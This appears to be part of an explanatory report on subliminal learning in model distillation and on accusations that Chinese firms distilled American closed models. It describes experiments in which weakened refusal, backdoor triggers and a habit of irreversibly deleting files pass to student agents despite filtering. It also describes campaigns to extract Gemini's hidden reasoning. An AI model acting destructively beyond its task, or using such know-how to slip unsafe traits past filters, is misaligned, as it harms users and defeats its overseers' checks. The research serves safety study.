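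Imagine a model with two weights, a and b. Its preference for cats is b, and its output on number tasks is a + b. Raising b by 1 in the teacher also raises its number output by 1. Training a student to imitate that output will raise both weights a little, so its preference for cats grows too. If the number output depended on a alone, JΔ would be zero and the student's preference for cats would not change. In a student from another family, b might not affect the preference for cats at all.

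### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem gives the direction of the effect but not its size, which may be zero or too small to notice. It also covers only one training step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* points out that real distillation takes many steps, and that nothing guarantees the later ones stay aligned with the teacher's update. Adam, the optimizer most developers use, rescales the step separately for each weight, which can break the guarantee even for the first step.

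The teacher also has to stay close to the starting point. Zhang and Chen trained small image classifiers and found that students followed their teachers closely over a wide range, but did worse once the teacher had moved too far for the linear approximation to hold.

The trait also has to leave some mark on the outputs the student sees. In another of Zhang and Chen's experiments, the teacher learned to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing while still reading handwritten digits correctly. The student learned only from the teacher's answers about digits. With a small, fully connected network, the student made the clothing error about 41% as often as the teacher, though that estimate has wide uncertainty. With a convolutional network, which is better suited to images, the student picked up almost none of the error.

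The theorem also does not explain the best-known experiment, in which a system prompt makes the teacher love cats. The teacher and student have the same weights, so Δ is zero. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the prompt shifts the model's internal activations in a roughly constant direction, called a steering vector, and that the student learns to produce a similar shift without the prompt.

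They tested this by removing the vector from the prompted teacher while it wrote its numbers, and its students acquired almost none of the trait. When they instead added the vector to a teacher without the prompt, the trait passed to its students. Undoing the learned shift in a trained student removed more than half of its new preference. Their account also predicts which traits will pass. For four animals, including raccoons and giraffes, adding the vector didn't make the model name the animal, and none of those preferences transferred.

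The steering account gives another reason to expect traits to pass poorly between model families. According to Blank and colleagues, a vector for "loves cats" has some effects related to its meaning, which different models may share, and others specific to one model. The model-specific effects shape the numbers that the model writes. When they steered the open model OLMo with its own trait vectors, it became worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen had written under the same traits.

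### Is the effect an artifact of LoRA?

Most of these students learned through LoRA, a method that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. Its rank setting limits how many independent directions each weight matrix can change in. Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning depends on this setting. In their wolf test, students named the animal 1.0% of the time at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights, known as full fine-tuning, and Blank and colleagues also found no effect with that method.

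Nief and colleagues found that the effect also weakened when the system prompt changed. The rank-32 student, trained under Qwen's default system prompt, mentioned wolves only 12.9% of the time when tested without it. A student trained under a prompt that identified it as ChatGPT mentioned wolves 97.9% of the time with that prompt and 0.9% with Qwen's.

Later results contradict the strong form of the objection. Lower ranks need higher learning rates, so Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank. Transfer then declined steadily from rank 1 to rank 256, instead of rising and then falling. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, the rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time and the fully fine-tuned student 3%. Full fine-tuning could also pass on the preference, but it needed orders of magnitude more data than rank 2 did, and repeating a small dataset didn't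 have the same effect as adding new examples.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that traits transferred with full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, a very small open model. They also used plain gradient descent, which Blank and colleagues had thought couldn't produce the effect.

LoRA therefore strengthens subliminal learning but isn't necessary for it. Feng and colleagues suspect that any constraint on training has this effect because it favors simple solutions. A student free to change every weight can fit each list of numbers separately, while a constrained student can fit them better by learning one general shift that explains them all. In support of this, they found that penalizing large weight changes restored the effect in high-rank students that had barely shown it. A developer who restricts fine-tuning to preserve the student's original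 character could inadvertently strengthen hidden transfer.

Some of the disagreement may also come from how traits are measured. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favorite animal in one word, yet brought up the teacher's animal in answers to everyday questions. A test that used only the direct question would have missed this.

### How much weakened refusal passes on

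König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) tested whether refusal, a safety trait, passes to a student model in the same way as the harmless preference for cats, in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*. They weakened refusal in two teachers, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, by subtracting a refusal direction from their activations, the reverse of what SafeSteer does. They then had each teacher answer up to 1,000 harmless prompts and trained a copy of the original model on the answers. For comparison, they trained a control student on the unaltered teacher's answers to the same prompts.

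Their transfer ratio, τ, is the student's increase in unsafe answers divided by the teacher's:

τ = (student's rate − control student's rate) / (weakened teacher's rate − unaltered teacher's rate)

A ratio of 0 means none of the damage passed, and 1 means all of it did. The rates below are the percentages of 100 harmful requests that received answers GPT-4.1 judged unsafe.

| Steering strength | Llama-2, teacher → student | Qwen2.5, teacher → student | τ for Llama-2 | τ for Qwen2.5 |
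|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 1% → 2% | 4% → 6% | – | – |
| −0.10 | 14% → 1% | 23% → 12% | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| −0.15 | 45% → 5% | 59% → 25% | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| −0.20 | 94% → 25% | 83% → 41% | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| −0.25 | 97% → 33% | 92% → 60% | 0.32 | 0.61 |

The Llama student stayed safe until its teacher had lost nearly all its refusals, while the Qwen student became less safe much earlier. König and colleagues suggest that Llama-2's safety training resists small changes better, but they didn't test this. The Llama figures in the last row are less reliable because 19% of that teacher's responses to the test prompts were degenerate.

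These effects are large, but the data weren't as clean as lists of numbers. The prompts were harmless and the answers were ordinary English. König and colleagues screened the answers for repetition and failed generations but not for signs of a more compliant attitude, so some of the transfer could have come through a tone that a careful reader would notice. They also didn't test whether steering in a random direction would do similar damage. Every student started from its teacher's weights, so they present the ratios as evidence about distillation within a model family.

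### Destructive habits in agents

An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by editing files or managing accounts. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a Llama-3.1-8B teacher to delete things. They had it write 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as listing directories or generating reports. They removed every plan that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 patterns for words such as "delete", "purge" and "wipe". They then trained a fresh copy of Llama on the remaining plans.

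In ambiguous test tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, the student could delete, archive, flag or investigate. Its first real action was destructive in an average of 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the untrained model. The rate varied widely across three training runs, at 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%.

Some of this increase came from the teacher's style rather than its preference for deletion. The teacher wrote terse plans that committed to one action at once, and a student that copies this style will sometimes commit to a destructive action. To measure the effect of style, Dang and colleagues trained another teacher on the same tasks in the same format, but replaced every destructive tool with a reversible one. Its student's first action was destructive in 6.9% of trials, compared with 16.4% for a student whose teacher had trained on random harmless tasks.

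They then let the agents take several turns, using tools that actually changed a simulated system. Agents could investigate without penalty before acting. The student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 6.4% for the untrained model and 11.2% for the student of the reversible teacher. The teacher's habit therefore still had a substantial effect after accounting for style.

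Nief and colleagues saw no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1 when they used number lists. Dang and colleagues' data may have carried a stronger signal than number lists because the training plans and the test both involved tools for handling files and accounts, and the training prompts still listed the destructive tools as options. This overlap makes their experiment more realistic but the data less obviously unrelated to the trait.

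### Skills pass more easily than backdoors

Some traits pass from teacher to student better than others. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) compared how well benchmark performance and backdoors transfer. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model behave differently when a certain trigger appears in the prompt. Their backdoored teachers refused any request that contained the trigger and otherwise behaved normally.

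Benchmark performance passed to some students through 3,000 number lists. The clearest case was Qwen3-0.6B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Its score rose from 50.0% to 56.3% when its teacher had trained on ARC's practice questions, and fell to 47.4% when its teacher hadn't. The two Gemma students' scores, which started much higher, hardly changed.

The result for GPQA, the test of very difficult science questions, is weaker than it looks. Training on number lists raised the average score of four students by 3.2 points. For Qwen3-0.6B, the gain was 3.5 points with a teacher trained on GPQA and 2.0 points with one that wasn't. That difference is three questions out of 198, based on a single training run with each teacher.

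*Beyond Owls* has firmer evidence that a skill can pass through unrelated text. The researchers trained a teacher model to count letters in phrases, had it answer ordinary instructions, and removed anything about counting or spelling. A student trained on 11,000 of these answers improved at letter counting from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a student trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6%. The student's gain reached 32.5 points when both models' training changed only their attention layers, the parts that relate tokens to one another.

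Backdoors, by contrast, generally did not pass through text. Mansurov and colleagues' teacher models refused almost every request containing the trigger, but students trained on the teachers' text refused only 1.7% of such requests on average, slightly less than the 2.2% for untrained models. Students trained to match the teacher's token probabilities refused much more often. The highest rate was 85.5%, for a Gemma student trained on ordinary questions, with a trigger made of common words such as "name" and "many".

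The theorem suggests this happens because a backdoor barely changes the teacher's outputs unless the trigger is present, so JΔ is close to zero on ordinary data. The small remaining change may shift a token's probability from, say, 3% to 4%. That shift is clear if the student is given the probabilities, but almost undetectable in one sampled token. Dang and colleagues also failed to pass on a triggered habit. Their teacher deleted things mainly when a certain phrase appeared, and its students inherited none of this, but the teacher itself had learned the rule only weakly.

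*Beyond Owls* seems to contradict these results, but its student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position. The teacher had learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, and it wrote 90,000 lists of numbers. The student then answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and for none with male names. The researchers also got some transfer from sampled numbers alone, using a steered teacher and 4.5 million lists.

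The difference in the amount of data could explain much of the conflict. In the backdoor experiments, Mansurov and colleagues trained all of the student's weights on 3,000 lists. Feng and colleagues also trained all of the weights, and could barely pass on a love of cats with more than eight times as many lists. Backdoors may be hard to pass through sampled text, but a test with 3,000 examples can't show that it is impossible.

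Closed models' APIs mostly withhold token probabilities. The chess-cheating students in *Beyond Owls* also learned from their teacher's 32 most likely tokens, so an outsider who had only the teacher's finished text couldn't have repeated that experiment as designed.

### When the teacher comes from another family

The theorem doesn't apply when a developer trains a Qwen or Llama model on Claude's outputs, because the developer has neither Claude's weights nor, usually, its token probabilities. If the student and teacher start from different weights, the student's first update depends on the whole difference between the two models' outputs, and it need not go in the same direction as the update that gave the teacher its trait.

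Transfer is still possible, and some appeared in the largest set of comparisons. Tang, Anand and Paulo trained thousands of small student models on number lists from teacher models with a favorite animal, varying what student and teacher had in common. They counted how often a student was more likely than every control student to name its teacher's favorite animal, and measured how much its probability of naming that animal had risen in those cases.

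| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with the same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo models with different starting weights and data | 37% | 2.5 points |
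| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer therefore doesn't strictly require shared starting weights, although Cloud and colleagues' failures had suggested it did. But without shared weights, the effect is usually small. The last column overstates its size because it leaves out the students that didn't beat the controls. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often came after training long enough to harm the student's general language ability. A few pairs showed much larger effects, with gains as high as 61 points between Pythia models that shared neither starting weights nor data order.

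Tang and colleagues found more consistent transfer between different models when the teacher scored the student's own text. In that setting, the student trains on the teacher's probabilities for animal names, even if no animal appears in the text. When the researchers excluded those names from the loss, almost nothing passed between Pythia models of different sizes. Much of the apparently hidden signal was therefore the trait itself, visible in the teacher's probabilities.

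Traits may pass between model families more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers, because different models share the meanings of words. Feng and colleagues describe an experiment called phantom transfer, in which a teacher with a strong preference, for example for the United Kingdom, answers everyday instructions. Even after filters remove the answers that hint at the preference, it can still pass to students from other families. Later researchers found that the remaining answers contained faint traces of the preference, which people and language models could often spot by reading. Tang and Yen's altered teachers passed attitudes to risk to students from other developers, which may be another example.

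Dang and colleagues ran a test closer to the safety concern, with a Llama teacher and a Qwen student. The student's first action was destructive in 25.5% of trials, compared with 16.2% for untrained Qwen, but in one of its three training runs the rate was only 3.6%. In the Llama experiments, copying the format of a harmless teacher's plans had raised the rate by 6 to 15 points. The Qwen test had no such control, so copied format could explain the entire 9-point increase. The gap was larger in a test with shell commands, where the Qwen student chose the teacher's preferred permission command first in 45% of cases and untrained Qwen never did, but that test had only 20 tasks.

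Only one of these experiments used a closed teacher and an open student. In it, Cloud and colleagues tried to pass a love of owls from GPT-4.1 to Qwen, and failed. König, Dang and Mansurov all used open teachers. For a student trained on a closed model from another family, the best guess is that meaningless, number-like patterns transfer little or nothing, perhaps shifting a simple preference by a few percentage points. Such a student probably inherits traits mostly through text whose meaning a reader could in principle detect. This guess is uncertain because it rests on small models and modest datasets, and Feng and colleagues found that more unique data strengthens transfer.

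The risk is higher when the two models' weights are related. A company that distills its own models often starts both from the same base. An outsider could do the same without knowing it if the closed service is a fine-tuned version of the open model the outsider starts from.

### What filtering can and cannot remove

Filtering can remove content that a filter can detect, such as refusals, slogans, dangerous commands and the teacher's name, so the student can't imitate it directly. It works less well against a trait spread thinly over the whole dataset. In the theorem, ‖JΔ‖² is a sum with one squared term for each output. Deleting an example removes its terms, but the sum of the remaining terms still can't be negative. To stop the transfer entirely, a filter would have to delete every example on which training had changed the teacher's output at all.

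Tang and colleagues found that the signal may need little structure. They counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's lists, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. The new lists had no meaningful order and no relation to the prompts. Pythia students trained on them still acquired 40% to 92% as much of the teacher's preference as those trained on the real lists, and OLMo students acquired 5% to 36% as much. Earlier researchers had found that shuffling numbers between replies removed most of the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma. The signal therefore seems to lie in the order of the numbers for some models and in their frequencies for others. Shuffling would not help a developer who wants working code or sound explanations.

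Asking another model to read the data doesn't solve the problem either. Dang and colleagues had a language model check their filtered plans for any hint of destruction. In an earlier test, it had caught all five cases that the keyword filter would have missed. It removed one of the 1,200 real plans, and student models trained on the rest still chose destruction first 41.8% of the time.

The filter itself may have helped pass on the habit. It removed between 39% and 84% of the deletion-prone teacher's plans, depending on the training run, but almost none of the control teachers'. This left only tasks for which the teacher hadn't proposed deleting anything, a pattern that can't be seen by checking plans one at a time. This can't be the whole explanation, because the habit also passed in larger models whose plans mostly survived the filter.

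*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) found that when a steered teacher writes the data, the gradients those data produce correlate with the teacher's steering vector, so auditors might be able to detect a hidden trait without reading the text. Dang and colleagues recommend testing the behavior of both teacher and student, and their results show that the choice of test matters. Their students showed the inherited destructive habit only when the instructions left the choice open. When a task explicitly forbade destruction, the students took destructive actions in 0% to 3% of trials in almost every condition.

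## How much closed-model output is used to train rivals?

How much a student inherits depends partly on how much of its teacher's output it trains on. For the commercial models at the center of the dispute, nobody outside the companies knows how much that is. A provider can count the requests it receives and try to work out who sent them, but it can't see which responses are used for training. The developer knows, but has little reason to publish this if the provider has forbidden the practice. Most of the public evidence comes from American AI companies, which compete with the developers they accuse, and from the US government, which wants to keep America ahead of China in AI.

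### Anthropic's counts

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In February 2026, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, it gave counts for five companies, including two of the original three.

| Disclosure | Company | Exchanges | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
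| February 2026 | MiniMax | over 13 million | not given | – |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | over 3.4 million | not given | – |
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | over 150,000 | not given | – |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July 2026 | 1.6 million |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July 2026 | 250,000 |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 | 860,000 |
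| September 2026 | Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 200,000 |
| September 2026 | Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 | 20,000 |

The last column divides each count by the length of its period. DeepSeek's September total is about half of Moonshot's, but it covers two weeks instead of three months, so DeepSeek sent more than three times as many requests per day. The figures don't show what the companies did outside these periods.

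Anthropic had also reported on Alibaba in a June letter to two senators. The letter described 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, or about 640,000 a day, according to *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, a news report on the stock exchange operator Euronext's site. This period overlaps with the September report's, so the two counts can't be added. If the June count was complete, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges came in the eight weeks after June 5, at more than 2 million a day. Either Alibaba collected much faster after June 5, or Anthropic got better at recognizing its traffic.

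### How Anthropic decided who was asking

A single request for training data usually looks ordinary. In February, Anthropic gave the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Anthropic became suspicious when tens of thousands of variations of the prompt, all aimed at the same narrow skill, arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Some of the accounts it linked to DeepSeek also shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronized patterns.

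Anthropic linked such groups of accounts to companies by comparing network addresses, request metadata, and infrastructure. Other companies sometimes told it they had seen the same actors on their platforms. Anthropic says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched metadata from the Moonshot campaign to the public profiles of senior staff. To identify MiniMax, it compared the timing of the requests with the company's public product roadmap. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

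Anthropic expresses high confidence in these attributions but hasn't published the records behind them, so outsiders can't check them. One source of error is that developers reach Claude through resellers, which may serve many customers at once. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Another reseller mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Sorting these requests by company takes judgment, and a mistake would attribute one company's exchanges to another.

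How the companies used the exchanges is harder to establish than who sent them. Not every exchange in the table became a training example. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges in ten days in June to Zhipu, and says most of them went to cleaning up output that Zhipu had already collected. Zhipu also had Claude grade other models' answers and filter training data. These uses all helped Zhipu train its models, but they didn't produce 3 million new answers for a student model to imitate.

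Anthropic also says that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning traces to distill its abilities into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It doesn't explain how it knows this, but it may have seen some of the work directly, because Alibaba's staff used Claude to help build the company's infrastructure for developing models. Another Chinese company, SenseTime, used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. A provider learns far more from this kind of use than from a list of questions.

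Anthropic has a commercial and political interest in these accusations. It supports American export controls on advanced chips, and in February it argued that distillation strengthens the case for them. It said that people who see Chinese progress as proof that the controls have failed are overlooking how much of that progress came from American models, and that distilling at this scale also requires advanced chips. These interests don't make the counts false, but they do give Anthropic a reason to include unclear cases.

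### Bought and relayed conversations

A developer can also get a closed model's output without sending the provider any requests. Some resellers save the conversations that pass through them and sell the transcripts, often without the users' knowledge. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought such transcripts from data vendors. The September report gives no count for SenseTime, and one would be hard to produce because the original requests came from ordinary users unconnected to the company. Anthropic's figures could therefore understate how much Claude output developers trained on, even if they overstate how many training examples came directly from its servers.

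According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company. The service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's. Anthropic infers from this that MiniMax created it to collect users' conversations for training. That is plausible, but a reseller could also offer only American models because its customers can't easily get them elsewhere.

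Other companies sent their own customers' requests to Claude. Anthropic says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and showed customers Claude's answers as if they came from its own model, Kimi. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges and extracted reasoning traces from them for training. DeepSeek did the same with selected users of coding tools. Xiaomi apparently answered its customers with its own model, MiMo, then replayed their saved conversations through Claude to produce training data.

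Real customers' requests are useful for training because they show what people want from a model, which invented questions may not. But relaying them also has an immediate commercial use, since the customer gets a better answer. Exchanges that Moonshot relayed but didn't save contributed nothing to training, and Anthropic doesn't say what proportion Moonshot saved.

The practice exposed customers who didn't know their requests were being passed to another company. Anthropic found names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people in the relayed traffic. One request contained working credentials for a Russian government database. These details make it more credible that requests were relayed, because it's hard to see why anyone handling such material would have knowingly sent it to an American company.

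### OpenAI and Google

In a February 2026 memo to the House of Representatives' select committee on China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American companies' work and of using new methods to get past OpenAI's defenses. Bloomberg saw the memo, and the Taipei Times (2026) carried its account. OpenAI had begun raising the matter privately soon after DeepSeek released R1. It had observed traffic that it believed came from DeepSeek and was meant to escape notice. The claim that DeepSeek wanted the output to train its next model is a reasonable inference rather than an observation.

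Google described a campaign of over 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini write out its full reasoning, which customers normally see only in summary. From the breadth of the questions, Google inferred that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says it recognized the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning traces, so the number of prompts doesn't show how many useful traces were obtained. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) points out that Google was assessing threats to its own products, in a document that casts the company as both victim and hero.

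Toner reviewed the three companies' disclosures for the Senate in April 2026 and judged Anthropic's the most detailed. She thought there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models. Similar reports from three competitors are better evidence than a report from one, but all three would benefit if the US government acted against their Chinese rivals.

### The American government's advisory

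In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI made the broadest accusation so far. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China). The agencies write that these companies extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They list the American models involved and the skills sought for each company.

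Some entries in the agencies' lists don't fit the claims around them. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. The twelve include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. Neither can have helped to train the original V3 or R1, which DeepSeek had released by January 2025. The agencies may have meant later updates, but GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 also came out after the period the agencies give. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released as an open-weight model.

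The agencies also say that DeepSeek's well-known figure of about $5.6 million for training V3 is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek stated in its technical report on V3 that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, including those on data. But many people misread it as the full cost of creating the model. The agencies don't estimate what the distilled data cost.

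The agencies describe the campaigns as "likely" known to the Chinese government. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that they present no direct evidence that the state directed the campaigns. It adds that the advisory is part of a wider push by the administration, which had already issued a policy memorandum on distillation. The agencies may well have intelligence they can't publish, so readers must decide how far to trust them. The errors in the dates are a reason for caution about the details.

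### What Chinese researchers have written themselves

Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government documents published by Chinese institutions. Its findings appear in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). These documents are the best evidence that closed-model output is used to train rivals, because the people doing the distilling describe it themselves and had no reason to exaggerate.

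In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with another OpenAI model. They trained a large Qwen model on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers reported using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training examples in foreign languages. They refined and scored these examples, then trained smaller Qwen models on them. Researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents.

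Reuters concluded that distillation has moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. It also found that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, though the government documents contain no instruction to distill American models. The papers are less informative about the leading commercial models. For example, a paper on a small Qwen model shows that Alibaba's researchers trained on OpenAI's output, but it doesn't show that the company's best models depend on it.

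An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents linked to the Chinese military drew on research by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that one military unit had GPT-3.5 summarize sensitive software code, then trained a domestic model on the summaries so that it could do the same work on a closed network. Some other examples involve no obvious American teacher model. One paper describes shrinking an image-processing model to fit on a drone, which is distillation in its original, money-saving sense. Counting every paper that mentions distillation would therefore overstate how much distillation draws on American models.

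### What the accused companies reply

Most of the accused companies have said little. Alibaba didn't immediately respond to questions about Anthropic's June letter, and none of the six companies in the government's advisory answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. They may be silent because they are guilty, because they are legally cautious, or because they don't want to dispute the claims in American newspapers.

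Moonshot has been more forthcoming. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused it of secretly distilling American models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to build Kimi K3. The company denied building K3 by distillation and credited its own innovations. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, who wrote sarcastically, "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS." Xian pointed out that K3 came out only two weeks after Fable's public release on July 1.

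Xian's timeline shows that Moonshot can't have built K3 mainly from Fable's output. It doesn't rule out a late round of fine-tuning, which takes far less time than pretraining, and it has no bearing on output from older Claude models. Anthropic's September report partly supports Moonshot on Fable. Anthropic writes that only one of its distillation cases involved Fable or its more restricted Mythos models, and it describes an attempt on Fable by Zhipu. The agencies nevertheless repeated in September that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable data for K3. Anthropic has much stronger evidence against Moonshot on older models, and denying that K3 was "built using distillation" doesn't rule out that distillation contributed to it.

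The Chinese government has defended the companies in more general terms. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports the Commerce Ministry's view that the accusations are groundless and that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation. The state newspaper that published it, the Global Times, complained that the agencies had provided no evidence. Chinese officials seem to have been more flexible in private. A US official told Reuters that, at a July meeting in Chengdu, the Chinese officials had said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitment.

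### American companies and Chinese models

The ministry also accuses Washington of a double standard. In July it asserted that many American AI companies had distilled Chinese models, but Chen and Li don't name any of them. A few cases are easy to document because the companies published them. The American company Thinking Machines used 400,000 worked solutions from QwQ-32B, an open-weight model by Alibaba, in its math experiment. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Microsoft researchers trained a Chinese model, Qwen, on answers from an American one, GPT-5-Chat.

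American companies also build products directly on the weights of Chinese models, which requires no distillation. In February 2025, the search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original censored. By July 2026, prominent American developers had made a run of such launches, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026). According to Chen and Li, nearly 200 American startups have asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models.

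These examples support the ministry's claim that distillation is normal and that borrowing goes in both directions. They don't show American companies doing what Anthropic accuses its rivals of, since Alibaba and DeepSeek had published those weights for other people to use, and nobody needed a false identity to get them.

### What 151 million exchanges amount to

The developers' technical reports provide figures to compare with Anthropic's counts. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion, and Alibaba pretrained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion. DeepSeek reported using 1.5 million examples for fine-tuning. It said that an internal version of R1 produced the reasoning examples and that an earlier DeepSeek model drafted most of the others for people to check.

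In its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek added that V3's pretraining text came from web pages and e-books. It said it hadn't deliberately included synthetic data, but acknowledged that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. A developer can therefore train on a closed model's output by collecting text from the web, without sending the model a request. These accounts come from the companies themselves, and they describe older models than those that could have learned from the exchanges Anthropic counted in 2026.

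To compare exchanges with tokens, suppose that the average exchange contains 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 English words, counting both the request and the response. Alibaba's total would then be

151,000,000 exchanges × 2,000 tokens = 302,000,000,000 tokens

or about 300 billion.

| Published dataset | Size | Alibaba's 151 million exchanges in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, pretraining | 36 trillion tokens | 0.8% of the tokens |
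| Kimi K2, pretraining | 15.5 trillion tokens | 1.9% of the tokens |
| DeepSeek-V3, pretraining | 14.8 trillion tokens | 2% of the tokens |
| DeepSeek-V3, fine-tuning | 1.5 million examples | 100 times as many examples |
| R1's outputs for its six students | 800,000 examples | 190 times as many |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong's set based on o1 | 10,750 examples | 14,000 times as many |

The average of 2,000 tokens is only an illustration, and the true figure could be much higher or lower. In long coding sessions, software typically resends the whole conversation with each request, so the same text may appear in dozens of exchanges. A careful developer would also throw away duplicates, failures and easy questions. Even if Alibaba kept only one exchange in twenty, it would still have 7.5 million examples, five times as many as DeepSeek used to fine-tune V3.

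This much closed-model output couldn't replace the text needed to pretrain a large model, but it could supply the fine-tuning stage many times over. Developers shape most of a model's alignment behavior during fine-tuning, so even if a student model took less than 1% of its training tokens from Claude, those tokens could shape much of its behavior.

Smaller numbers of exchanges can matter too. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic first attributed to DeepSeek would come to about 300 million tokens, which is tiny compared with 14.8 trillion. But the exchanges outnumber the Shanghai researchers' examples by 14 to 1. Anthropic says its own research found large gains in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it hasn't published figures, so it's unclear how many would be enough.

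### How much does distillation explain?

The three American agencies call distillation the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement." A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Anthropic made a weaker claim in February, saying that the companies' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models.

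Toner disagreed with the stronger version, telling the senators that distillation surely helps but was unlikely to be the sole or even the primary reason Chinese developers could follow American ones so closely. She said Chinese engineers are innovative and Chinese companies have other ways to obtain American secrets, such as hacking and hiring. She sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, so she isn't an obvious ally of the Chinese companies. But she was relying on public information from before April. Anthropic had disclosed 16 million exchanges by then, and its later counts are more than ten times as large. In November, after those counts were public, two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations also told Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both were anonymous, as was the US official, and people close to the companies have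 their own reasons to play down distillation.

The agencies argue from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which they say "indicate" that distillation is central. Scale is good evidence that the companies valued the output, but weaker evidence of how much their models improved, because a company may collect far more than it needs when access is cheap and could end at any time. The arithmetic above also suggests that the two sides may be talking about different things. Distillation could be central to how a company fine-tunes its models but not to how it builds them, which also takes trillions of tokens of other text, a workable architecture and many chips.

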